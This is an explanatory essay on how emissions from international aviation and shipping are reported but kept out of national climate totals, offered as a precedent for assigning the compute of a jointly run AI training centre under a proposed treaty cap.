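# Aviation and shipping emissions outside national totals as a precedent for shared AI compute

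## National emission totals, compute caps and the question that links them

Under the United Nations climate agreements, countries measure the greenhouse gases from international flights and voyages but leave them out of the national totals that their emission targets cover. *The struggle to cut emissions from international aviation and shipping*, a paper from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, gives 2022 emissions of 436 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for aviation and 706 million for shipping. (Carbon dioxide equivalent converts each gas into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.) Shipping alone comes close to Germany's 746 million. In 1997 governments gave responsibility for these emissions to two UN agencies, one for aircraft and one for ships, and both still have it.

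Some proposals would cap the computation used to train AI systems, much as climate treaties cap emissions. If states under such a cap ran a computing centre together, and their treaty gave the centre its own allowance, the centre's computation would not count toward any country's total. Emissions from international flights are treated in roughly the same way now.

### What a national total is

A greenhouse gas inventory estimates all the emissions that human activity causes in one place over one period, normally a country and a calendar year, and the removals, such as the carbon that growing forests take up. The method comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Compilers usually multiply activity data, such as the tonnes of diesel a country burns, by an emission factor, such as the carbon dioxide that a tonne of diesel gives off (IPCC, 2008). They mostly do not measure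 emissions directly. They make these calculations for narrow categories such as cars, then add up the results across energy, industry, agriculture and land use, and waste to get the national total.

A country's total generally covers emissions on its territory and in the offshore areas under its jurisdiction. Activities that cross borders need an allocation rule to decide which country's total their emissions count toward. Road vehicle emissions count where the fuel is sold, so a lorry that fills its tank in Luxembourg and burns the diesel in France adds to Luxembourg's total. Emissions from fishing count toward the country that supplied the fuel. Pipeline leaks count toward the country where that section of pipe lies, so one pipeline can add to several totals. None of these rules is obviously the fair one, but each assigns the emissions to a country.

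National totals exclude some emissions altogether, for different reasons. Countries report carbon dioxide from burning wood and other biomass on a separate line because any net loss of carbon should already appear in their land-use figures, so leaving it out of the energy sum avoids counting it twice. Emissions from international transport fuel are also excluded, but no other line in any country's total includes them. The same is true of emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter. These are a smaller item, but they bear more directly on joint projects because they come from states acting together.

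The inventories go to the secretariat of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty that underlies the later agreements. Industrialised countries must submit theirs by 15 April each year, with annual figures from 1990 to no more than two years before the submission. The secretariat's latest compilation, *National greenhouse gas inventory data for the period 1990–2024* (UNFCCC, 2026), covers 42 submissions, with the United States the only industrialised party missing. The British total fell from 785.8 million tonnes in 1990 to 377.8 million in 2024, a drop of 51.9 per cent. People quote figures like these when they argue about whether a country has kept its commitments.

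A national emission total is an estimate that compilers keep revising. In 2026 the UK lowered its total for 1990 by 2.28 per cent, or about 18 million tonnes, a larger revision than any other country made to its total for that year. The total also depends on what is counted. For all the industrialised countries together, emissions fell by 31.0 per cent between 1990 and 2024 without land use and by 38.9 per cent with it. Neither figure includes these countries' emissions from international transport fuel, which rose.

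### How targets attach to the total

The Kyoto Protocol, which governments adopted in December 1997, turned the national total into a legal limit for the industrialised countries, which climate law calls Annex I Parties. Annex B of the treaty text, UNFCCC's *1997 Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), has 39 entries, 38 states and the European Community, each with a percentage. Most European countries have 92, Japan has 94, Russia 100 and Iceland 110. The limit follows by multiplication:

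assigned amount = Annex B percentage × emissions in 1990 × 5

The five is the number of years in the period, 2008 to 2012. Japan now reports its 1990 total as about 1,266 million tonnes, which gives an assigned amount of roughly 5,950 million tonnes for the whole period. The official figure was based on the estimates of the time. Japan could emit more in one year and less in the next. It could also buy part of another country's assigned amount, which was then subtracted from the seller's, so trade shifted the limits between countries without raising their sum.

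Under Article 4 of UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* (2015), every party, rich or poor, writes its own nationally determined contribution, a pledge that it "intends to achieve", and submits a new one every five years. Parties must prepare these pledges, pursue domestic measures towards them and account for the result, but the treaty sets no emission limit for any of them. UNFCCC's *Further guidance in relation to the mitigation section of decision 1/CP.21* (2018) contains the accounting rules, which commit parties to strive to cover every category of emissions, to keep each category once they have included it, and to explain any that they leave out. The rules are compulsory from a country's second pledge onwards.

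Countries must report emissions from bunker fuels, the fuel sold to aircraft and ships for international journeys, but only as a memo item that is not added to the national total. UNFCCC's *Emissions from fuels used for international aviation and maritime transport* explains that the Kyoto limits on Annex I Parties therefore do not apply to them. Bruegel notes that governments need not include a path for cutting these emissions in their Paris pledges, and argues that the "international" label therefore weakens their incentive to try. This claim about incentives is plausible, but Bruegel's paper does not test it. The paper also lists other reasons why the two industries keep emitting, including untaxed fuel and the lack of a global carbon price.

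### ICAO and IMO

The two agencies with the task are the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO). Their members are governments, and airlines and shipping companies have no vote. ICAO dates from 1944 and, by its own account, became a specialised agency of the UN in October 1947. It has 193 member countries, and 36 of them, including the United States, China, India and Brazil, sit on its Council, according to ICAO's *Member States*. IMO deals with the safety and security of international shipping and with pollution from ships. Its founding convention dates from 1948, but it first met in January 1959. It had 176 member states in 2025, according to IMO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Both agencies have several times as many members as Kyoto's list of 39, so most governments in either body had no Kyoto target.

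### Compute and three kinds of limit

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP per second, the figure on a chip's specification sheet, measures speed. A training run produces a model. Thousands of chips process a large body of data for weeks or months, while the software repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's internal numbers until its predictions become good.

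A run's compute can be calculated much like emissions in an inventory, by multiplying an activity by a factor. If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, reach 40 per cent of that speed in practice and run for 90 days, they perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. These inputs are invented round numbers, but an operator would have records of the actual values.

People who want to regulate AI favour compute mainly because it can be measured. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article, Christoph points out that cloud companies already meter and bill by the chip-hour. He thinks compute is an even better measure than carbon because a regulator could verify it independently, whereas rules about what a model can do or say involve subjective judgement. His comparison with measuring carbon at the smokestack is slightly off, since national inventories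 mostly estimate emissions from fuel data. That probably helps his case, because climate accounting has worked for decades on such estimates, and compute logs would be no worse. He also concedes that "Compute is not harm". This is a larger difference, because a cap on FLOP limits an input to the danger and not the danger itself.

There are three limits that a treaty could place on training compute, and they constrain different things.

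- A per-run limit is a ceiling on any single training run. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a company could train twenty models at 9 × 10^25 each and break no rule, although it would have used 1.8 × 10^27 in all. Such a limit also needs a definition of one run. Christoph lists the splitting of workloads to stay under a threshold among the problems that his own scheme would face.
- A global cap is a ceiling on the training compute of all parties together in a given period. If the cap were 10^27 FLOP a year, those twenty models would break it on their own. The cap does not settle who may use what.
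- A national quota is the part of the global cap that one state may use. It works like an assigned amount under Kyoto, and it needs an allocation rule in the same way. When a company from one country trains a model on rented chips in another, somebody has to decide whose quota shrinks.

Christoph's own proposal caps compute without setting national quotas. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap their total compute, and developers would obtain tradable permits. Safer developers would need fewer permits per unit of compute. Because companies rather than states would hold the permits, the question of what a state owes for a jointly owned centre would arise only if governments divided the cap among themselves.

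### A shared centre under a cap

A pooled facility is a computing centre that several states own and run together. States usually want one for access, because few countries can assemble all the chips, electricity, water and working supply chains needed to train the most powerful systems. Christoph describes much of the world as dependent on a handful of jurisdictions for chips and cloud access, and calls pursuing self-sufficiency costly and unrealistic for emerging economies. He proposes spending the revenue from permit auctions on auditing and evaluation in the countries that lack them. A shared centre would go further by giving those countries machines to use.

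A compute cap strengthens the case for sharing. If negotiators divide the cap roughly according to what each state already has, a small state's quota will be too small for even one serious training run, and the treaty will forbid it from building more. Small states could get round this by pooling compute in a shared centre. If members contributed from their own quotas, however, each would have less compute for its own use. The treaty could avoid this by granting the centre a separate allowance that counts against no state's quota, which is presumably why the idea would appeal to negotiators.

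Suppose four states share a cap of 100 units a year. States A, B, C and D have quotas of 40, 35, 10 and 5, and the remaining 10 units go to a centre that all four own. At the end of the year each state has used exactly its quota and the centre has used 14 units. The total is 104, which is over the cap even though every state kept to its quota. The centre's meters record the excess. The treaty could make the state where the centre stands responsible for the extra 4 units, or the owners in proportion to their shares, or the state whose researchers booked the machines in December. If it does not assign responsibility, there is an accountability gap, meaning a measured quantity for which no state has to answer.

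Climate law has dealt well with a similar case. Both treaties let a group of states meet a target jointly if the group tells the secretariat in advance how much each member may emit. Under Article 4.5 of the Kyoto Protocol, each member became responsible for its own level if the group missed its combined target. Paris makes each member responsible for its own level whether or not the group meets its target. If the group is an organisation that has itself joined the treaty, as the European Community could under Kyoto, the members are responsible both individually and together with the organisation. In the example above, an equivalent clause would allocate the centre's 10 units among A, B, C and D before it began operating. Negotiators therefore knew in 1997 how to make individual states responsible for shares of a joint effort, but in the same protocol they did not assign bunker fuel emissions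 to any state.

No treaty caps training compute, and no pooled facility has an allowance of this kind. The comparison is an analogy between an arrangement governments have lived with since the 1990s and one that exists only in proposals, and it could fail in two obvious ways. First, aviation and shipping emissions may have risen mainly because people wanted to fly and had no clean fuel to do it with. Bruegel grants that alternative fuels for long flights are not yet available at scale. If that is the main cause, leaving these emissions out of national totals did little harm and is only a weak warning for compute. Second, shared compute may be easier to assign to countries than these emissions are, because an airliner takes on fuel in one country and burns it over several others and the open sea, while a computing centre stays where its owners built it and a treaty could list those owners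 by name.

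## How bunker fuel is reported but left out of national totals

The country where an aircraft or ship takes on fuel reports the emissions from that fuel. Its inventory compilers calculate the emissions from suppliers' sales records and enter them on one of two lines, depending on whether the journey was domestic or international. Only the domestic line counts toward the national total.

### One tonne of fuel, from sale to memo item

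Converting fuel into carbon dioxide is the easy step. Jet fuel is about 86 per cent carbon by weight, and every 12 grams of carbon that burn take up 32 grams of oxygen from the air and leave as 44 grams of carbon dioxide. The gas therefore weighs about three times as much as the fuel:

0.86 × 44 ÷ 12 ≈ 3.15 kg of carbon dioxide per kg of fuel

UNFCCC's *Detailed information on electricity trade and international bunker fuels* (1996) gives an emission factor of 3.155 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of jet fuel, wherever the aircraft flies, and about 3.15 for the fuel that ships burn.

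Suppose a container ship loads 2,000 tonnes of fuel oil in Rotterdam and burns it all sailing to New York and then to Brazil. (The quantities in these examples are invented.) At 3.15 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of fuel, it emits 6,300 tonnes. Both voyages cross a border, so Dutch compilers report the emissions as a memo item under marine bunkers, outside the Dutch national total. American and Brazilian compilers report nothing, because no supplier in their countries sold the fuel. If a small coaster buys 50 tonnes in Rotterdam and burns it on the way to another Dutch port, the resulting 157.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide count in the Dutch total.

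An airliner might fill up in Sydney with 55 tonnes of jet fuel, burn 25 of them on the way to Perth, exchange some passengers there and burn the other 30 flying to Singapore. The IPCC's guidance classifies each segment separately. The first starts and ends in Australia, so its 78.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide count in the Australian total. The second ends abroad, so its 94.7 tonnes are a memo item. The supplier's records show only a single sale of 55 tonnes, so the compilers have to get the split from another source, such as flight data. If they class the whole sale as international because the flight ends in Singapore, 78.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide drop out of the Australian total.

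The results go into a standard table. GHG Institute's *Sectoral background data for energy*, a lesson for inventory compilers, lists its columns: the quantity of fuel in energy units, the emission factor, and the emissions of carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide. The summary tables repeat the totals under the heading "Memo items".

### The rules from 1996 to the Paris Agreement

The rule for reporting bunker fuel began as a technical instruction. The 1992 convention does not mention international transport, although governments had argued about it before the convention came into force, according to the UNFCCC's *Information on greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and maritime transport* (2005). They settled on the method in the IPCC's inventory guidelines: compilers estimate these emissions, leave them out of the national total and report them separately. Annex I Parties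 should make two entries, one for aviation and one for shipping. Developing countries should do so "to the extent possible, and if disaggregated data are available".

On 11 December 1997, governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol and, with it, decision 2/CP.3 on how to count emissions under the protocol. In paragraph 4 of the decision, printed in the UNFCCC's record of the conference, they recalled that the IPCC guidelines already excluded bunker fuels, rather than deciding this anew. They also urged the convention's scientific advisory body to work further on including these emissions in countries' overall inventories. A separate article of the protocol told industrialised countries to pursue reductions through ICAO and IMO.

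Several governments treated the exclusion as provisional. In UNFCCC's *Emissions resulting from fuel used for international transportation* (1999), a collection of their views, Australia called separate reporting "a sufficient interim approach" while ICAO and IMO worked on a policy. The European Union wanted the question of inclusion settled before 2005, in time for negotiations on the next round of targets. It noted that including the emissions in national inventories would require changing the IPCC guidelines, which decision 2/CP.3 had fixed for the first round.

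Governments never made that change. For the same rule, the UNFCCC now cites the later decisions 24/CP.19, which covers the annual inventories of Annex I Parties, and 18/CMA.1, which contains the reporting rules of the Paris Agreement. The interim approach has therefore outlasted the protocol for which governments confirmed it.

### Where the record breaks

Emission factors cause few of the problems with reported bunker emissions. When the UNFCCC compared countries in 2005, their carbon dioxide factors hardly differed, apart from one country's improbably high figure for diesel oil. A few countries used factors for methane and nitrous oxide that were a hundred or a thousand times the median, but these gases make up only about 1 per cent of the reported total for aviation and 2 per cent for shipping. A more serious problem is that memo items and the figures for domestic flights both leave out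 the other ways aircraft warm the climate, such as through the clouds they cause. In 1999 the European Union, citing the IPCC, put aviation's overall effect at two to four times that of its carbon dioxide alone.

The fuel statistics are weaker. UNFCCC's 1996 paper gives two figures for ship fuel sold worldwide in 1990: nearly 100 million tonnes from the United Nations and an estimated 150 million from the oil industry. The UN figure leaves out some countries, including China and Russia, which explains at least part of the difference. Burning the missing 50 million tonnes would emit about 158 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than half of the 281 million tonnes that industrialised countries together reported from all bunker fuel, air and sea, for that year. The International Energy Agency, the EU's statistical office and ICAO also collected fuel data, but each used its own methods and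 categories, which had changed over time.

The same paper lists 34 industrialised countries, of which 20 reported a carbon dioxide figure for bunker fuels for 1990 and only seven gave separate figures for aviation. Germany and the United States each gave one number for aircraft and ships together. Belgium, which has one of Europe's largest ports, gave none, although the secretariat estimated 15.1 million tonnes for 1992 from energy agency data. The gaps matter because Kyoto measured most countries against 1990, so anyone who later wanted to put bunker fuels under the targets would have had to reconstruct the missing 1990 figures.

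Reporting improved over time. By the 2004 submissions, 34 Annex I Parties estimated emissions from international aviation and 25 from shipping, though some of those without shipping estimates are landlocked. Among developing countries, 55 of the first 100 or so national reports included figures for aviation or shipping. Countries that left them out usually did so because they had no statistics on the fuel.

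Even a complete record of sales shows only where ships and aircraft buy fuel, which may have little to do with where they go or whose goods they carry. Fuel can make up more than half of a ship's operating costs and its price varies between ports, so ships load it where the schedule and price suit them. Aircraft on long flights usually carry only what they need to reach the next airport, because extra fuel adds weight, but on short routes they may load enough for several stops. In 1993 the Netherlands supplied 12.3 per cent of the fuel oil that ships bought worldwide for international voyages, and Singapore supplied 10.4 per cent. Singapore had not yet joined the convention when the secretariat published these shares, so about a tenth of this fuel was outside the reporting system. In 2002 the Netherlands' memo item for shipping was equal to almost 27 per cent of its national total, compared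 with 1.2 per cent for the reporting industrialised countries as a group.

### Drawing the line between domestic and international

How a country divides fuel between domestic and international use can change its position against its emissions target. In 2005, the UNFCCC found no uniform approach to this split. Some statistical agencies went by the tax on the fuel, some by the flag or the country of registration, and others asked the oil companies or the airlines. Where only a total existed, compilers estimated the split from numbers of landings and take-offs or from spending on jet fuel. A few countries could not separate the two uses and assigned all the fuel to one of them. In some countries, national agencies defined international transport differently from one another. ICAO's definition also differs from the IPCC's, as Australia pointed out in 1999, so compilers cannot simply copy ICAO's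 figures into an inventory.

Emissions reclassified from domestic to international drop out of the national total and, under the Kyoto Protocol, also stopped counting toward the country's target. A government close to its limit would therefore benefit from classifying doubtful fuel as international. The 2005 review does not accuse any government of doing this, and attributes the problems to statistical systems that could not distinguish the two uses. Still, reported emissions from domestic and international shipping moved in opposite directions in 1990–1992 and again in 1996–1999, which the secretariat traced to the American figures. Reclassified fuel would produce that pattern, but so could a real shift between domestic and international shipping, and the review does not establish which occurred.

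### Operations under the UN Charter

Paragraph 5 of decision 2/CP.3 contains a second exclusion, which gets much less attention. Countries must also keep emissions from "multilateral operations pursuant to the Charter of the United Nations", such as peacekeeping missions, out of their national totals and report them separately. The wording is firmer than in paragraph 4, on bunker fuels, because governments made a decision and wrote "shall not" instead of recalling an existing guideline with "should not". Emissions from operations that fall outside this exclusion must go into the totals of "one or more Parties involved", a default that paragraph 4 lacks.

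The exclusion came from Washington, where the Pentagon insisted on it over the State Department's concerns, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. The Pentagon had first asked to exempt all military operations and training, but no other agency supported this. The administration argued for the narrower version on the grounds that no country should hesitate to join a humanitarian or peacekeeping operation for fear of exceeding its emissions budget. In *Climate Change/Military*, a 1998 memo, Steinberg, Stern and other advisers told President Clinton that the Pentagon was "reasonably satisfied". They gave Desert Storm, the 1991 war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, as an example of what the agreement exempted. The United States led that war with Security Council authorisation, so on their reading the exemption covered a coalition that one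 country dominated.

It is hard to say how much countries have reported under this heading, because the line often has no number. Canada marked it "included elsewhere" in its 2023 inventory, and Turkey marked it "not occurring" in its 2021 inventory. The GHG Institute explains that the reporting rules also let governments withhold the fuel quantities if their secrecy rules require it, although they should still report total emissions.

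Figures for armed forces in general suggest that the gaps are large. *Military greenhouse gas emissions reporting* (Parkinson, 2025), a study for the campaign group Scientists for Global Responsibility, compares what five countries reported to the UN with what their own defence ministries published. The ministries' figures were on average 95 per cent higher for 2021. The US ministry's figure was 39.0 million tonnes, against 17.9 million reported to the UN. Parkinson adds that only 37 of 70 leading nations reported any military emissions to the UN for 2023.

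Not all of the difference is missing from national totals. In the British and Australian cases, it came mainly from military bases, whose emissions compilers may have entered under another heading, such as ordinary buildings. In the American and German cases, the main problem was overseas operations. Parkinson attributes much of this to the exemptions, and thinks that emissions from foreign bases need not appear in inventories. But paragraph 5 is narrower than that. If a country runs an operation abroad that is not under the UN Charter, some country's national total should include the emissions, so where they are absent, the more likely causes are poor reporting or fuel recorded as international bunkers. The default rule assigns emissions to "one or more Parties involved" without settling which party or in what shares, so two governments can each assume that the other has counted the fuel.

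The operator may keep better records than the states do. Peacekeeping makes up 41.6 per cent of the greenhouse gas emissions that the UN system reports for itself, according to *Reducing the climate impacts of UN Peacekeeping* (2025), by the Conflict and Environment Observatory, a British charity. Peacekeeping emissions have fallen since the UN adopted an environment strategy for its missions in 2017, though the closure of large missions in Darfur and Mali may account for part of the fall.

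The exemption for multilateral operations is the nearest thing in climate law to a separate allowance for a pooled computing facility. Bunker emissions come from airlines and shipping companies, and governments are involved only indirectly. A multilateral operation is set up by states together, with a known list of members, and they exempted it so that joining would not use up any of a member's own emissions budget. A separate allowance for a shared computing centre would serve the same purpose, but it would have a ceiling, whereas paragraph 5 sets no limit on what an operation may emit. As the Desert Storm example suggests, a treaty that exempts joint projects also has to define how joint they must be. Otherwise, a centre with ten members on paper might qualify even if one state ran nine-tenths of the work.

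### Measured and bound

For 1990 the Netherlands reported 40.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from bunker fuels, 35.9 million of it from ships. Its Kyoto limit was a percentage of its 1990 national total, which excluded these emissions, and later bunker emissions did not count toward the limit either. If Rotterdam had sold twice as much ship fuel, the ships' exhaust would not have brought the country any closer to its limit.

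A reported figure binds a government only if someone compares it with a limit and that government must make up any excess. Expert teams review the bunker figures that Annex I Parties submit. They have asked governments how they separate domestic from international fuel and queried emission factors that looked wrong, and the data improved as a result. But if a country's bunker emissions double, reviewers have no limit to compare them with. Better data can affect compliance with a national target only by correcting the split between domestic and international fuel. When compilers find that fuel they had recorded as international was burned between two domestic airports, they move its emissions into the national total, where they count toward the country's target.

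## The eight proposed ways of assigning the emissions to countries

Governments have to agree which emissions from international flights and voyages belong to each country before any country can be held responsible for them. In 1995 they asked the climate convention's secretariat for a paper on the possible rules. The secretariat set out eight in June 1996, in the same UNFCCC paper that gave the fuel statistics for 1990.

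The container ship from the previous section, which emits 6,300 tonnes of carbon dioxide on fuel from Rotterdam, shows how much the eight rules differ. Suppose that a Greek company owns the ship and that it sails under the flag of Panama. It takes German machinery to a buyer in New York, then Canadian paper to a buyer in Brazil, burning half the fuel on each leg. The list notes which rules the secretariat considered less practical because they needed too much data or left part of the emissions uncovered.

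1. No allocation. Countries go on reporting the emissions as a memo item, and nobody answers for the 6,300 tonnes.
2. In proportion to national emissions. Every country takes a slice, whether or not it has a coast.
3. Place of fuel sale. The Netherlands answers for all 6,300 tonnes.
4. Nationality of the company, the registration or the operator. Greece answers for everything if ownership counts, and Panama if the flag does.
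5. Departure or arrival of the vessel (less practical). If the two ends of each voyage share its emissions, the Netherlands and Brazil answer for 1,575 tonnes each and the United States for 3,150.
6. Departure or arrival of the passengers or cargo (less practical). Germany, the United States, Canada and Brazil answer for 1,575 tonnes each.
7. Origin of the passengers or owner of the cargo (less practical). If the buyers already own the goods, the United States and Brazil answer for 3,150 tonnes each.
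8. National space (less practical). Countries answer for what the ship emits in their own waters. Most of the 6,300 tonnes falls to nobody, because the ship burns most of its fuel on the open sea.

### Leaving the emissions out or spreading them evenly

Leaving the emissions unallocated needs the least data, only a world total. It suits countries that sell a lot of fuel or have large airlines, because none of these emissions count against their targets. The secretariat thought ICAO and IMO might help control the emissions, but neither agency is a party to the convention, so governments would still have to decide who bore the final responsibility. Governments could game this option only through how they divide fuel between domestic and international use.

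Sharing the emissions in proportion to national totals is nearly as simple. The secretariat put international aviation at 435 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990, out of about 26,000 million from all sources, or 1.7 per cent, which it rounded to 2. Each country would therefore add about 2 per cent to its total for aviation and about another 2 per cent for shipping. The aviation figure was too high because it was based on 138 million tonnes of fuel, which included domestic flights, as ICAO's secretariat pointed out in its submission to UNFCCC's *International Transportation* (1999). *National allocation of international aviation and marine CO2-emissions*, a Dutch study by van Velzen and Wit (2000), gives 243 million tonnes for international flights alone, or 1.14 per cent. The correction cuts Japan's addition for aviation from about 22 million tonnes to 13 million.

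This rule favours countries with many international flights but low domestic emissions, such as Switzerland and, because of its nuclear power, France. It penalises countries with heavy industry and few international flights, especially the former Soviet Union. Landlocked states would also take on a share of shipping emissions. Airlines and shipping companies could not shift emissions between countries by changing where they refuel or register. For the same reason, a government that reduced flights to its own airports would see almost no change in its share. Norway objected to the rule in 1999 because it gave individual countries so little reason to act.

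### Where the fuel is sold and who runs the vessel

Allocation by fuel sale would have needed the smallest change to existing practice. As the United States told the UNFCCC, governments already used this rule for reporting but had declined to use it for targets. Compilers could have added the memo item to the national total and would no longer have had to separate domestic from international fuel. The rule is also already used for road transport.

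Allocation by fuel sale is hard on countries that sell a lot of fuel to foreign airlines. The secretariat's figures for jet fuel on scheduled flights in 1993 show how it compares with allocation by the airline's country of registration. Airlines registered in the United Arab Emirates took on 0.30 million tonnes of fuel worldwide, while all airlines together took on 1.38 million tonnes in the Emirates. The country would therefore be assigned about 0.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by registration and 4.4 million by fuel sale. Russia would be assigned less by fuel sale. Its airlines took on 3.30 million tonnes of fuel, against 1.72 million sold in Russia, which gives 10.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by registration and 5.4 million by fuel sale. For the United States the two fuel figures, 14.41 and 14.52 million tonnes, are nearly the same.

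Airlines can avoid a fuel-sale rule by tankering, which means loading extra fuel where it is cheap and burning it on the next flight. Ships can do this much more easily. If a port's government taxed fuel to reduce its allocated emissions, ships would fill up elsewhere and global emissions would hardly change. Norway warned that the rule would favour fuel ports in countries outside the Kyoto Protocol. In 1996 Singapore and Gibraltar were not even in the climate convention, and Gibraltar alone sold 1 per cent of the world's ship fuel oil.

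Allocation by nationality avoids the problem of fuel ports, but a ship's owner, manager and register may each be in a different country. The secretariat thought that using the country of registration had one data advantage, because under IMO's rules ships log their fuel deliveries and report them to that country. But the registering country often has little say in how the ship operates.

In 1995 Panama's register held 15.0 per cent of the world's cargo tonnage and Liberia's 13.5 per cent. Liberia was not a party to the convention. By ownership, Greece led in 1992 with 14.8 per cent, followed by Japan with 13.3 per cent. Japan led both lists by number of ships, but large ships burn more fuel, so tonnage is the better guide. Van Velzen and Wit put shipping emissions at 366 million tonnes in 1990. If emissions were proportional to tonnage, which is only roughly true, Panama would be assigned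 about 55 million tonnes by registration, slightly more than Denmark's domestic emissions. Greece would be assigned about 54 million tonnes by ownership, compared with 7.7 million by fuel sales.

Nationality is also the easiest thing to change. An owner can move a ship to another register, and an airline can merge, move its base or lease its aircraft from abroad. Norway said it dropped the option because many of its ships sailed under foreign flags and ownership could move quickly between countries. The secretariat added that Greek and Norwegian ships mostly trade between other countries, so their emissions would be assigned to countries that received little of the cargo.

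### Following the journey, the cargo or the airspace

Allocation by route needs records of each flight or voyage and the fuel burned on it, and governments would have to share them. The secretariat thought this feasible for long journeys and much harder for ships that make many short stops. An estimate based on movements alone would miss differences in speed, and a ship that goes 25 per cent faster can burn twice as much fuel. The rule disadvantages countries with busy hubs, because it assigns them emissions from passengers who only change planes there. Ship operators could game it by adding a call at a port in a country without a target, so that less of the voyage started or ended in a country that had one. Tankering no longer helps, because the fuel's origin does not affect the allocation.

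If the rule assigns emissions by the journey of the passengers or cargo instead of the ship or aircraft, an extra stop doesn't change which countries are responsible. The emissions from shipping a machine from Germany to New York go to Germany and the United States, wherever the ship calls on the way. The rule should therefore help ports and airports that mainly handle transit, and burden the places where trips and shipments begin and end. It also requires much more paperwork, because somebody has to divide an aircraft's fuel between its passengers and freight. In 1996 nobody had a system for collecting the data or a method for the calculation.

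Allocation by the passenger's origin or the cargo's owner comes closest to the polluter-pays principle, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and allocation options*, a review of the debate. It would shift emissions towards rich countries, whose residents take many of the flights that leave poorer ones. But airlines mostly keep their data on passengers' origins private, and cargo can be sold at sea. A trader could presumably arrange such a sale to keep emissions off one country's account.

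Allocation by national space applies the territorial rule of national inventories to ships and aircraft, so each country is assigned what they emit in its airspace and waters. This requires matching flight paths or shipping routes to fuel use. It assigns more emissions to large countries under busy air routes and fewer to islands. There would be little need to game the rule, since it would already leave over half of aviation's emissions unassigned. The secretariat did not consider it feasible for either industry.

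### What the national shares came to

The Dutch civil aviation authority commissioned van Velzen and Wit to calculate the emissions that 23 countries would be assigned under each rule. They used a computer model with data on flights between more than 50,000 pairs of cities in 1992. As a proxy for airline nationality, they used each country's share of traffic, measured as passengers and freight carried multiplied by distance. As a proxy for the origin of passengers and owners of cargo, they used national income, which they called a crude assumption. The table gives some of their results for aviation in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide.

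| | National emissions | Fuel sale | Airline nationality | Aircraft route | Passenger or cargo route | Passenger origin or cargo owner | Airspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 56.8 | 44.2 | 52.9 | 44.5 | 45.8 | 62.7 | 11.3 |
| Japan | 12.9 | 18.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 | 17.5 | 37.0 | 2.6 |
| Former Soviet Union | 36.3 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| United Kingdom | 6.7 | 16.6 | 20.5 | 16.5 | 17.8 | 10.9 | 3.7 |
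| Canada | 5.3 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| Netherlands | 1.9 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Spain | 2.6 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| Switzerland | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Countries outside the 23 | 87.5 | 88.1 | 71.9 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 43.0 | 47.7 |

Three of the rules, fuel sale, aircraft route and passenger or cargo route, give most countries nearly the same share. Two of them are close partly because the model assumed that every aircraft buys its fuel where it takes off, which ignores tankering, the practice of carrying extra fuel for later flights. Assigning emissions by airline nationality shifts them from holiday destinations such as Spain to the countries whose airlines bring the tourists. Assigning them by airspace leaves about 128 of the 243 million tonnes not assigned to any country.

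For shipping, van Velzen and Wit compared only two ways of dividing the emissions, and the differences are much larger. Dividing them in proportion to national emissions would assign the Netherlands 2.9 million tonnes. Dividing them by fuel sales would assign it 33.2 million, equal to a fifth of its domestic emissions. Switching from the first method to the second would also raise Belgium's share from 2.0 to 12.5 million tonnes and lower the former Soviet Union's from 54.7 to 6.0 million.

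A large share would not by itself have made a Kyoto target harder to meet if governments had also added aviation to the 1990 figure, because the limit would have risen too. The difficulty would have come from growth in aviation emissions after 1990. Van Velzen and Wit assumed that the Netherlands would cut its domestic emissions by 10.1 million tonnes by 2010 to meet its target. They projected that its aviation emissions, allocated by fuel sale, would rise by 3.6 million tonnes over the same period, cancelling more than a third of the cut. In Switzerland, the rise would have cancelled more than three-fifths of the cut.

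These figures are less precise than their decimals suggest. Van Velzen and Wit checked their model against official fuel statistics and were reassured by the totals for the 23 countries, which were 155 million tonnes in the model and 153 million in the statistics. But the statistics include 41.1 million tonnes for the former Soviet Union, compared with 1.8 million in the model. Without the former Soviet Union, the model's total is 37 per cent higher than the statistics. For the United States, the model's figure is more than twice the official one, at 44.2 million tonnes against 19.5 million. Van Velzen and Wit acknowledged large uncertainties about both countries, neither of which could separate domestic from international fuel. An American negotiator who accepted the fuel-sale rule in 2000 would therefore have been guessing how much the country's assigned emissions would be, and the uncertainty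 was larger than the difference between most of the rules.

### Why governments chose none of them

The convention's scientific advisory body narrowed the list in 1996. It dropped the proportional rule, allocation by passenger origin or cargo owner, and allocation by national space. It kept fuel sale, nationality, no allocation and the two rules based on routes, although the secretariat had marked both route rules as less practical. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, the body assessed each method on whether a country could control the emissions it received, whether the data would be precise enough, and whether the result would be fair. None of the remaining rules did well on all three. The data for fuel sale were precise enough but governments had little control over the emissions, while allocation by route was fairer but had worse data.

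The size of the transfers was one obstacle. Fuel ports and airport hubs had the most to lose if emissions were assigned by fuel sale, and flag states if they were assigned by registration. But the size of the transfers cannot be the whole explanation, at least for aviation, where three rules gave nearly the same result and choosing among them would have redistributed little. Judging by their 1999 submissions, many governments appear to have still been arguing about whether to allocate the emissions at all.

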